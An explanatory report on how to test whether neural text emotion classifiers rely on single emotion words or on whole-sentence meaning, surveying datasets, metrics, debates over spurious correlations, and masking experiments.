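# Keywords or whole sentences: how to test what a neural emotion classifier relies on

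## What does it mean for an emotion classifier to rely on keywords?

A text emotion classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing, usually a sentence or a short post, one or more labels from a fixed list of emotions. Given "I am furious about this", a working classifier returns anger. That answer may come from composition, which means working out the meaning of the sentence from how its words combine, or it may come from the single word "furious". A classifier relies on keywords when a few words largely determine its output, regardless of the rest of the text.

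Researchers have long suspected that most classifiers take the shortcut. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020) wrote of nearly all existing systems that "presumably, they purely learn word associations instead of actual event interpretations". This claim is a premise for their method, not a result.

### Labels and models

Most label sets come from psychology. Paul Ekman's six basic emotions are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and Robert Plutchik's eight add trust and anticipation. For *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), raters labeled 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions, including gratitude, remorse and grief, plus a neutral label. A comment can have several labels, though 83% have only one. Finer labels require finer distinctions between words, but the same swear word is among the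 five most typical words for anger and for annoyance.

Most emotion classifiers today use one of two kinds of model. The first is a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. Developers train it first on a large amount of ordinary text and then on labelled examples. Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used transformer, adding an output layer that gives each label its own score. Such a model has access to word order, so it could in principle tell "furious" from "not furious", but training doesn't force it to if the word "furious" alone predicts the label well enough.

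A prompted large language model needs no labelled examples. The user describes the task and lists the permitted labels, and the model writes its answer. Researchers also use such models in place of human annotators. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4 this way. Prompted and fine-tuned models differ mostly in where a reliance on keywords could come from. Researchers can search a fine-tuned model's labelled corpus for words that give the label away, but a prompted model may have no such corpus, so they have to judge it by its behaviour.

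### The parts of an emotional sentence

The emotion word is only one part of a sentence about an emotion. Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019), in *GoodNewsEveryone*, had crowdworkers mark these parts in 5,000 news headlines. In one headline, a couple "infuriated officials by landing their helicopter in the middle of a nature ...". The emotion word is "infuriated", the officials feel the anger, and the couple is its target. The landing is the stimulus, the event or situation that causes the emotion.

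If the headline began with "A cheerful couple", a method that relies on emotion words would find both joy and anger but could not determine who felt which, as Bostan and colleagues point out.

Writers also leave out the emotion word. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) compares "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". Neither sentence names a feeling, but people infer relief from the first and sadness from the second because of what they know about tyrants and dogs. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of an overtaking car that forces a driver off the road, which readers will associate with fear. Text like this, which conveys an emotion only through the situation it describes, is keyword-free.

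### Word lists, word counts and scores

The simplest emotion classifier looks up each word of a text in an emotion lexicon, a list that links words to emotions or to positive and negative tone, and counts the matches. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, one of the best known, covers more than 14,000 words.

Unlike a keyword list, a bag-of-words model learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points to each label. Its input records which words occur but not their order, so "My sister is furious and I am delighted" and "My sister is delighted and I am furious" are the same input. This makes the model a useful baseline, since its score on a test set shows how well single words alone can predict the labels.

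Scores need some care. The usual one is F1, which for a single emotion is

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)),

where TP counts the texts that rightly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it and did not. Macro F1 is the plain average over all labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The BERT model of Demszky and colleagues reached a macro F1 of .46, an average that hides a range from .86 for gratitude down to zero for grief. Merging the 27 emotions into Ekman's six raised it to .64. Progress on the full set has been modest: *Emo Pillars* (2025) gives about .55 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

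AUROC uses the model's raw scores instead of its final labels, so it does not depend on the cut-off for assigning a label. For anger, it is the probability that a random angry text gets a higher anger score than a random text without anger, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC also works for parts of a model, such as single neurons. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) counted the neurons in large language models that separated one emotion from all the others with an AUROC above .9.

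*CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested a range of methods, including some that use only individual words, on tweets labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions. A classifier built on the affect words of LIWC, a psychological word list, scored an average F1 of .35. A bag-of-words model scored .57, or .60 when it gave less weight to words common across the tweets. DeepMoji, a neural network pretrained on a huge collection of tweets with emojis, scored .59, and CARER's own system, built on short word patterns, scored .79.

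The scores for the eight emotions match these averages only if larger classes count for more, so the averages are not macro F1. With equal weights, the plain bag-of-words model falls to about .41, DeepMoji to about .38 and CARER to about .69. Under either weighting, the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scores about as well as DeepMoji, a pretrained neural network. This doesn't show that DeepMoji also relies on keywords, because two systems can reach the same score by classifying different texts correctly.

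### Where the sentences come from

A classifier learns whatever link between text and label its corpus contains, and the way people collect a corpus can create that link.

Saravia and colleagues searched Twitter for 339 hashtags, such as #depressed for sadness and #mad for anger, and used the last hashtag of each tweet as its label. They then replaced the hashtags with a placeholder so that the model could not get the label from them. The tweets still come from people who put their moods into words, and these people may well name the feeling again in the body of the tweet. Troiano and colleagues add that such labels can be noisy, because a hashtag need not express what the writer feels.

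Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emotion"* describes the public version of the tweets as English tweets with six basic emotions (Hugging Face is a site that hosts datasets and models). The six are the same as Ekman's, except that love replaces disgust. In one copy on Hugging Face, "i didnt feel humiliated" is labeled sadness, as is a tweet whose writer can go from "feeling so hopeless to so damned hopeful" in good company. Another file in the same style on Hugging Face gives the label fear to someone who "didnt feel as intimidated" as at the start of a class. In these rows, the label matches the emotion word but not the meaning of the sentence, so a classifier that handled the negation correctly would be marked wrong for doing so. These few rows don't show how common such labels are.

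GoEmotions seems much less affected by this problem, because Demszky and colleagues didn't use hashtags or search for emotion words to find comments. They started from Reddit forums with at least 10,000 comments, filtered out the most offensive language, kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and sampled at random from the 315,000 that remained after several rounds of balancing.

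Keywords and labels can still become correlated in this dataset, for less obvious reasons. To balance the emotions, the team used a pilot model trained on only 2,200 examples to predict each comment's emotion, then removed some comments from the most frequently predicted emotions. With so little training data, the model presumably recognised remorse best in comments that contained "sorry". The raters then saw each comment without its thread and had instructions to choose neutral if they were not certain of any emotion, which probably moved many comments without keywords into the neutral class. Finally, for training and testing, the team dropped every label that only one rater had chosen.

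Demszky and colleagues measured how strongly each word is associated with each emotion, on a scale where anything above 3 is highly significant. "Thanks" scored 75 for gratitude and "lol" scored 66 for amusement, while the highest-scoring word for grief, "died", scored 6. Raters agreed most on the emotions with high-scoring words, and BERT did best on emotions with "overt lexical markers", namely gratitude, amusement and love.

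This fits keyword reliance, but BERT may have done worst on grief, relief and realization because it had too few examples of them. They are the rarest labels, and admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief. The word scores also don't give the share of gratitude comments that contain "thanks", which we would need to know to estimate how well a classifier could identify gratitude from that word alone.

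Other corpora differ from GoEmotions in how their texts were chosen or written. Bostan and colleagues chose some of their headlines at random and others for a high count of words from the NRC lexicon. For crowd-enVENT, Troiano and colleagues started with an emotion label and paid writers to describe an event that had made them feel that emotion, which produced 6,600 descriptions. For each of 1,200 of these descriptions, five readers then tried to identify the emotion.

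The label in crowd-enVENT is the emotion the writer reports having felt, so it doesn't have to be named in the text. For enISEAR, an earlier and smaller corpus that Hofmann and colleagues used, writers completed the sentence "I feel [emotion name], when ...", so the emotion word is in the prompt and the answer describes the event. Both methods are much more likely than a hashtag search to produce texts without emotion words, though neither guarantees it.

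### Two classifiers and four sentences

Imagine two classifiers that label the writer's current emotion. The first, a word spotter, has a lexicon in which "furious" means anger and "delighted" means joy. It returns the emotion of the first such word it finds, or neutral if it finds none. The second, a sentence reader, determines who feels what and whether they still feel it.

| Sentence | What the writer feels | Word spotter | Sentence reader |
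|---|---|---|---|
| I am furious about this. | anger | anger | anger |
| I am not furious any more. | neutral | anger | neutral |
| He told the whole office what I had begged him to keep secret. | anger | neutral | anger |
| My sister is furious and I am delighted. | joy | anger | joy |

(One could quarrel with the betrayal in the third row, where some people would put sadness. Hardly anyone would put neutral.)

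A classifier that relies on keywords and one that uses the whole sentence are indistinguishable on "I am furious about this". Replacing "furious" with "delighted" switches both to joy, so even necessity, the probability that replacing a word changes the label, is the same for both. Attribution scores, which measure how much each input word contributes to a prediction, would presumably rank "furious" highest for both.

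The other three sentences do separate them, though not equally well. A bag-of-words model can get "I am not furious any more" right without using word order, by learning that "not" counts against anger. But if the test includes both the sentence about the two sisters and a version with their feelings swapped, the model can't get both right, because they contain the same words and it must give them the same answer.

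Now put the two classifiers through an ordinary test of 1,000 texts, of which 970 resemble the first sentence and 10 resemble each of the others. The reader gets everything right. The spotter gets 97%, having failed on every text where the sentence mattered. In general the gap in accuracy is

(1 − p) × (r − s),

where p is the share of easy texts on which both succeed, and r and s are the accuracies of reader and spotter on the rest. A more realistic reader that solves 60% of the hard texts would lead by 0.03 × 0.6, or 1.8 percentage points.

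That is small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. In GoEmotions, three or more raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments, though most comments had just three raters. Macro F1 doesn't solve the problem, because it gives equal weight to each emotion, not to each kind of sentence. If nearly all the anger texts contain an angry word and nearly all the joy texts contain a happy one, the keyword spotter does well on both. AUROC has the same problem, since it compares scores over the same lopsided set of texts.

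The problem gets worse if some labels are based on the word rather than the text's meaning, as in the tweet from the person who didn't feel humiliated. Suppose the 10 negated texts and the 10 texts about sisters are all labeled anger because they contain "furious". The spotter now gets 990 of the 1,000 right, and the perfect reader gets 980.

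## When is reliance on an emotion word a fault, and when is it sensible?

The word spotter wins that last test because "furious" predicts the label anger even in texts whose writers aren't angry. Most people would blame the labels for that. But "furious" also predicts anger in correctly labelled text, and researchers disagree about whether relying on the word there is a fault.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "spurious", the usual term for a feature (here, a word) that a model shouldn't rely on. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two things vary together without a causal link between them. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists three other meanings in language research: a correlation that exists for no good reason, one that doesn't carry over to new contexts, and any correlation at all between a single word and a label. "Furious"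 goes with anger for a good reason, but the correlation fails in some contexts, such as negation and sarcasm. It also counts as spurious under the last meaning, as every correlation between a single word and a label does.

### The case against all single-word correlations

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They assume that in a language understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label. With K labels, this means that

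p(y | xᵢ) = 1/K

for every word xᵢ and every label y. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word goes with praise in almost any sample of reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, a model that has learned the correlation has learned something about the habits of reviewers and nothing about how words combine into meaning.

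Real datasets don't satisfy the assumption, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple account of why. Imagine a source of positive and negative texts in which "amazing" is equally common in both. Someone draws texts from it one at a time and, whenever a negative text contains "amazing", discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the collected texts that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is then

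1 / (2 − r),

which is 0.5 if r is 0, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 0.5. It only makes the bias easier to detect. (Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people really collect data like this, only that the outcome is similar.)

To detect such a bias, they count the n occurrences of a word and compare p̂, the share that come with a given label, with p₀, the share one would expect if the word carried no information:

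z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

A word is an artifact if its z is above a threshold, which is raised to allow for the number of words tested. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words and a significance level of 0.01, the threshold is about 5.

In an invented corpus with six equally common emotions, p₀ is 1/6. If 45 of the 60 texts with "furious" are angry, z is about 12. If "that" occurs in 15,000 texts and 2,750 of them are angry, the rate is 18.3% instead of the expected 16.7%, but z is still 5.5. Both words are artifacts by this test, although only "furious" would help a classifier much. A high z shows that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is strong or that there is anything wrong with it. Judging by the word scores for GoEmotions, "thanks" would be one of the strongest artifacts in that corpus.

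Gardner and colleagues tested whether models use these correlations in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a fine-tuned model each word as its entire input. On SNLI, a large inference corpus, the label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On a corpus about a hundred times smaller, the difference was 2 points. So the models had picked up the correlations, though Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

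A model also doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for such patterns in MNLI, another inference corpus, then had a language model edit them out of the texts to see whether a classifier's predictions changed. The odds of one label were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on this pattern.

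Gardner and colleagues also concede that exploiting the link between "amazing" and praise is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. They consider the word misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Most users of an emotion classifier want accurate labels, so the strict view gives them little reason to object to a model's reliance on "furious" in itself. They should object if the model uses the word in a way that makes the labels wrong.

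### Why the correlations won't go away

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to Gardner and colleagues with a toy grammar for sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Each sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Suppose that half the sentences are positive and that writers negate one sentence in ten, whatever the sentiment. Then 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, because negation is rare. Single words carry no information about sentiment only if the topic is unrelated to the sentiment and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. A larger grammar adds further conditions, so real language will almost never meet them all. It would be odd to call a corpus biased because people write "furious" more often than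 "not furious".

If the reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will correlate with positive sentiment too. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment as it was, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Correlations can't reveal this difference. In a perfectly balanced corpus, "amazing" would correlate with nothing, although changing it would still reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the harmful correlations from the many harmless ones requires domain knowledge.

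He also expects the harmful ones to fail more easily. The link between "pizza" and praise fails when the reviewers dislike pizza, whereas the link between "amazing" and praise would fail only if the word changed its meaning. This seems right, but a model that relies on "amazing" alone would also do worse in a forum where people negate or joke more often, which is what worried Gardner and colleagues.

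Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing the data, that is, adding or removing texts until the words no longer predict the labels, can't remove all the correlations. In one of their examples, the training set consists of "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes the test of Gardner and colleagues. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If the pairs are balanced as well, longer combinations can still predict the labels. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. There may be a useful level of balancing in between, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave that open.

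Gardner and colleagues show, under some strong assumptions, that editing existing texts removes single-word correlations from biased data in practice only if about half of the edits change the label. In an existing set of edited film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. Texts leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. Readers rely heavily on such assumptions to infer the emotion in text without keywords, such as "my dog passed away". By the same reasoning, anger is a sensible default for a short text that contains "furious" and little else.

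A classifier that relies on an emotion word by default shouldn't be certain of its answer, though. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier returned positive with 99.99% confidence, and three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that can abstain in such cases. They say their example shows that the problem exists, but one sentence can't show how common it is.

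### Necessity and sufficiency

The dispute so far treats reliance on a word as one thing. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, split it into two, using ideas from the theory of causation. Let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label a text would have if its i-th word were xᵢ, and let x₋ᵢ be the rest of the text. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the word for label y are

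PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an angry text containing "furious" would no longer count as angry if the word were replaced with a different one that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that a text that isn't angry and doesn't contain "furious" would become angry if the word were added. Joshi and colleagues define both for a single text and then average over texts, so the result depends on the collection as well as on the word.

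They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that this makes almost every feature in language somewhat spurious, because context can nearly always change a word's effect. PN separates irrelevant features from those a model needs. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has low PN and low PS, so a model should ignore it. In "The differential will not grow", "not" has high PN because without it, nobody could tell whether the sentence contradicts an earlier one about the differential growing. It has low PS because adding "not" to a random sentence pair rarely produces a contradiction. A model therefore has to use "not", but only together with the rest of the sentence.

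To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (when most words of the second sentence also occur in the first), and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 random examples, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly above 0.

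### What happens when researchers try to remove a feature

If a word is necessary for a correct prediction, making a model ignore it should hurt the model's performance. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large on MNLI. They compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they added mostly to neutral examples.

They balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label, then trained the model only on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and vice versa. The choice of training group made no large difference for "!!", but a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the right answer was entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high- and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. With high overlap, it may be enough to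 know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

Next they tried erasing each feature from the model's internal representation. Their method trains a probe to detect the feature in the model's activations, removes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing most of the word-overlap feature took about 300 rounds, after which accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment. Erasure was supposed to help on these pairs, because a shortcut based on overlap gives the wrong answer on them. Ravuru and Srivastava saw similar damage with another erasure method, which lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points.

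Balancing doesn't remove a necessary feature from the representation either. After each of three debiasing methods, a probe could extract word overlap about as easily as before, or more easily. One of the methods, which discards training examples until the feature no longer predicts the label, made "!!" much harder to extract. The other two had little effect on it. So finding "furious" in a model's activations is no evidence of a fault, because a model has to represent "furious" to classify "not furious" correctly.

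*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) applies necessity and sufficiency to the elements of a classifier's last layer instead of to words, and trains the classifier to give more weight to elements that are both necessary and sufficient. This may avoid some of the problem, since a single element can represent a combination of words such as "not good".

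### Names, topic words and emotion words

All of these experiments are about inference, and emotion classification involves different kinds of words. The table places four of these kinds according to how much a reader's label depends on them, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Kind of word | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | "Alexander" | near 0 | near 0 |
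| Topic word | "funeral" | varies with the text | low to moderate |
| Negation | "not" | high where it occurs with an emotion word | low |
| Emotion word | "furious" | moderate | moderate |

Reliance on people's names is the clearest case of a fault. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the names of people in a sample of 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries. With Moroccan names, a widely used emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets as anger than it did with the original names, and 33% fewer as optimism. With British names, it labelled only 3% more as anger. Some of the new names probably didn't fit their tweets, which can shift predictions by itself, so the comparison between countries is more informative than either figure alone. The classifier gives Moroccan names some sufficiency for anger, and it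 is hard to see why a reader would give them any. Even Schwartz and Stanovsky, who defend default assumptions, make an exception for social stereotypes.

It is harder to say whether reliance on topic words is a fault. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, found that certain topics go with certain emotions in emotion corpora. In ISEAR, a collection of people's reports of emotional events, death goes with sadness, accidents with fear and exams with joy. They left one topic at a time out of the training data and compared the classifier's F1 score on that topic with its score on topics it had seen. On ISEAR, the score was 59 on unseen topics and 68 on seen ones. The averages over five corpora were 62 and 66, and on two of the five the gap was one point. Some of this gap may come from unfamiliar vocabulary rather than from a learned link between topic and emotion.

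Wegge and Klinger treat topics as a confounder, something that distorts the link between text and label. Their example is "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral", where pride fits better than sadness. A model that predicts sadness here treats "funeral" as sufficient for that label. But the word is still relevant, unlike a director's name, because many readers would change their label if the funeral were a wedding. In text without emotion keywords, the topic word often names the stimulus.

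Their attempts to remove the influence of topics fit this. Deleting topic words from the event descriptions in enISEAR lowered the score on unseen topics from 69 to 54. Training the model to represent less information about the topic raised the score on unseen topics from 59 to 65 on ISEAR, but halved it from 46 to 23 on a corpus of political tweets. These drops suggest that topic words are not as irrelevant as "!!".

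An emotion word such as "furious" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sentence to express the writer's anger. If one replaces "furious" with "amazed" in "I am furious that he read my diary out to the whole class", many readers will still see anger, because the event described also conveys it. In "I am furious about this", however, the word is the only evidence of anger. "I am not furious any more" and "my sister is furious" both contain the word without expressing the writer's anger.

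The right amount of reliance on an emotion word differs from text to text, so a test can't require that changing the word always changes the prediction or that it never does. The second requirement works for names, but not for emotion words. The average right amount also differs between corpora, and is presumably higher in tweets whose writers name their moods than in descriptions of events.

Ravuru and Srivastava regard sentiment words as inherently legitimate evidence. In each of two sets of film reviews, they found ten word patterns that strongly predicted the label. They could test five in one set and eight in the other, and BERT exploited none of those. They had expected this because sentiment words correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures". But their edits remove a word while keeping the sentiment of the text, so an edit could replace "brilliant" with "superb".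 A classifier that only spots words would pass such a test if its lexicon contained both. Their result, from a single training run, suggests that BERT doesn't depend on particular sentiment words, but it may still depend on sentiment words as a group.

### A working criterion

How much reliance is too much therefore depends on how people read the same texts. From here on, this report uses its own criterion. **Reliance on an emotion word is sensible if the word is as necessary and as sufficient for the model's label as it is for the human label, and a fault otherwise.** Joshi and colleagues come close to this criterion when they suggest training models to match the necessity and sufficiency of features in the data.

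To apply it, one needs a word's necessity and sufficiency for the model as well as for people. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) defines both for a model by using its prediction in place of the label. The paper's hate speech example shows that a good model can depend heavily on a word. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

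In an invented example, a tester replaces "furious" in 100 texts that both the readers and the model label as anger. The tester then inserts "furious" into 100 texts without the word that neither the readers nor the model label as anger.

| Edit | Human labels that change | Model labels that change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "furious" in 100 angry texts | 30 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Insert "furious" in 100 non-angry texts | 40 | 90 | 0.50 |

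The necessity of "furious" is 0.30 for human readers and 0.80 for the model, so in at least 50 of the angry texts, readers still found anger without the word but the model no longer labeled the text angry. The word's sufficiency is 0.40 for readers and 0.90 for the model, so in at least 50 of the other texts, the word made the model label the text angry when readers found no anger. This model relies on "furious" too much in both respects. A model with scores of 0.30 and 0.40 would pass, even though the word often decides its answer. A model with scores of 0.05 and 0.10 would fail because it relies on the word less than readers do.

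One also has to compare the labels text by text, because the model and the readers can have equal totals and still disagree on individual texts. If the model and the readers each changed their label on 30 of the 100 angry texts, but never on the same ones, their necessities would match, yet they would disagree on 60 texts.

The human figures also contain noise, because some labels will change when new readers label the same angry texts unedited. If 10 in 100 change, then perhaps only about 20 of the 30 changes are due to the missing word, and the model's excess over the human figure is larger than it looks. With 100 texts, the margin of error on a gap of 0.50 is about 0.12, so the gaps in the table are too large to be chance, but a gap of 0.10 could be. How large a gap is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do in use.

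The choice of edits also matters. Replacing "furious" with "livid" shouldn't change anyone's label, so the readers and the model have to see the same edited texts. Balkır and colleagues generate their replacements with a language model trained only on neutral texts, so that the new words don't hint at the original label. Labels for edited texts have to come from readers, even in a corpus such as crowd-enVENT, where the original labels come from the writers, because writers can report what they felt about a real event but can't do the same for a sentence someone else has altered.

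A weakness of using readers as the standard is that hurried annotators may go by the emotion words, and a model that does the same will then pass. Asking several careful readers helps, as does including conflict cases, where the emotion word suggests a different emotion from that of the whole text. However, Joshi and colleagues got conflicting results from two such challenge sets for the same feature.

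Testing one word at a time can also hide keyword reliance. Suppose a text contains both "furious" and "livid". Replacing only "furious" doesn't change a word spotter's prediction of anger, because "livid" is still there. The necessity of "furious" is therefore zero on this text, even though emotion words completely determine the prediction. To detect this reliance, the test must remove all the emotion words at once.

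## What happens when the emotion words are removed?

A classifier that depends on emotion words as a group should do badly on texts that contain none. To get such texts, some researchers mask the emotion words in existing texts, which takes little work but leaves sentences unlike those a model normally sees. Others write new texts without emotion words.

### Tweets with a gap

An early large test was a competition, the Implicit Emotion Shared Task, which Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) describe in *IEST*. They presumed that most classifiers use emotion words whenever they can, and so never have to learn subtler signs. They searched Twitter for 21 words such as "furious", "afraid" and "happy", each followed directly by "that", "because" or "when", since such tweets are likely to go on to describe what caused the emotion. They discarded tweets with a second emotion word, replaced the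 remaining one with a placeholder, and had 30 teams predict which of six emotions the missing word belonged to. In one tweet, the placeholder is followed by "when you feel like you are invisible to others", and the expected answer is sadness.

Before masking, a list of the 21 words would have been enough to predict every label correctly, because the words defined the labels. After masking, random guessing would score a macro F1 of about 17, on a scale of 0 to 100. The organisers' baseline, a bag-of-words model that also used pairs of neighbouring words, scored 60, and the winning system scored 71. The baseline's improvement over guessing was therefore nearly four fifths of the winner's, even though it used no emotion words and very little word order. Eleven of the 30 teams scored below the baseline, two of them only because they returned labels outside the six.

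So the remaining words still revealed a lot. Some of them describe events that most people feel the same way about. Klinger and colleagues quote "when my child was born", from the ISEAR reports, as a text without an emotion word, but they concede that "child" and "born" may themselves have positive connotations.

Grammar probably helped too, since "It's ... that" can take "disgusting" or "surprising", but hardly "afraid" or "furious". The organisers also didn't check for a space before the emotion word, so some tweets have "un" directly in front of the gap, which fits "happy" but not "angry". A classifier can use clues like these to guess the missing word without recognising how the writer feels.

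The winners largely treated the task as guessing the missing word. Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (2018), in *Amobee at IEST 2018*, trained a language model on a huge collection of tweets and used it to calculate how likely each emotion was to fill the gap. They then combined this model with several others. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their task mixes classification and word prediction.

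When Klinger and colleagues gave the task to crowdworkers, the automatic methods outperformed them, possibly because the systems used subtle clues that people don't use. The systems could learn from 153,000 training tweets which words Twitter users use in which contexts, while a crowdworker has to guess a stranger's word from a single tweet. In one tweet, a stepmother comes home to find that the boys haven't gone to Austin with the writer. The organisers think she is probably happy, but say the news could also cause anger or sadness.

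People had done badly on tweets before. In *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* (2017), 33 students labeled 825 tweets with Ekman's emotions and were considerably less accurate than every neural classifier in the study. The paper attributes this to the lack of context in short texts and to some of the students not being native English speakers.

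By the previous section's criterion, a model should depend on a word as much as readers do. Human scores on the masked tweets are a poor measure of how much readers depend on the missing word, because the correct answer is the word the writer chose, and a reader who understands the tweet perfectly well can still choose another.

### Masking the event instead of the word

The competing systems were trained on masked tweets, so their scores show how much information is left in a text without its emotion word. They don't show how a classifier trained on ordinary text performs when the emotion words are removed. In *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets*, Oberländer, Reich and Klinger (2020) trained a new model for each kind of masking, so their results have the same limitation.

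They used five corpora in which annotators had marked some or all of the cue (roughly the emotion word), the stimulus, the target and the experiencer (whoever feels the emotion). They replaced one part at a time with a placeholder and compared the result with that of a model trained on the whole text. The table gives RoBERTa's macro F1. A dash means the corpus doesn't have that annotation.

| Corpus | Whole text | No cue | No stimulus | No experiencer | No target |
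|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-Stimulus (constructed from emotion predicates) | 98 | – | 99 | – | – |
| Emotion Cause Analysis (literature) | 68 | – | 7 | – | – |
| REMAN (literature) | 66 | 5 | 47 | 56 | 42 |
| ElectoralTweets | 34 | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| GoodNewsEveryone (headlines) | 31 | 27 | 7 | 30 | 5 |

The near-zero scores on REMAN without the cue and on Emotion Cause Analysis without the stimulus look more like failed training than missing information. A model that gives every text the same label has a recall of 100% for that label and 0% for all others, so with six emotions its average recall is about 17%. RoBERTa's average recall on Emotion Cause Analysis without the stimulus was also 17%. Oberländer and colleagues also tested an older kind of neural network, a bidirectional LSTM, which improved from 39 to 48 on the same masked texts. The texts must therefore have contained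 information that RoBERTa didn't learn to use.

The same oddity appears in the headlines, where masking the target brought RoBERTa down to 5 although the emotion word was still there. In REMAN the LSTM also lost most when the cue was missing, falling from 25 to 8, so the cue probably matters in those literary texts. It is hard to tell from a score of 5 how much it matters to RoBERTa.

The cases where masking changed almost nothing are easier to trust. In Emotion-Stimulus, about a third of the sentences had a marked stimulus, and hiding it left the score at 98 or 99. The sentences come from a collection organised around emotion predicates, so an emotion word was presumably still available in each of them. A classifier can do almost perfectly on this corpus without knowing what happened to anyone. (ElectoralTweets has an unchanged score for a duller reason. Only 29 of its 4,056 tweets had a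 marked experiencer, so there was hardly anything to mask.)

The headlines show the opposite. Nearly 95% of them had a marked cue, usually one or two words long, but masking it lowered RoBERTa's score only from 31 to 27. Oberländer and colleagues suggest that a transformer may compensate for a missing part from the surrounding context. RoBERTa did poorly on headlines even when they were unmasked, but it could learn to do almost as well without the emotion word. A model trained on the unmasked headlines may still have relied on those words.

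### Vignettes written without emotion words

The only way to avoid gaps altogether is to write the texts from scratch. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short stories, or vignettes, that convey strong emotions only through what happens. They cover eight emotions from Plutchik's scheme in their most intense forms: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion appears in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure, with four vignettes for each combination. This design lets researchers check whether a model has recognised rage or merely a story about money.

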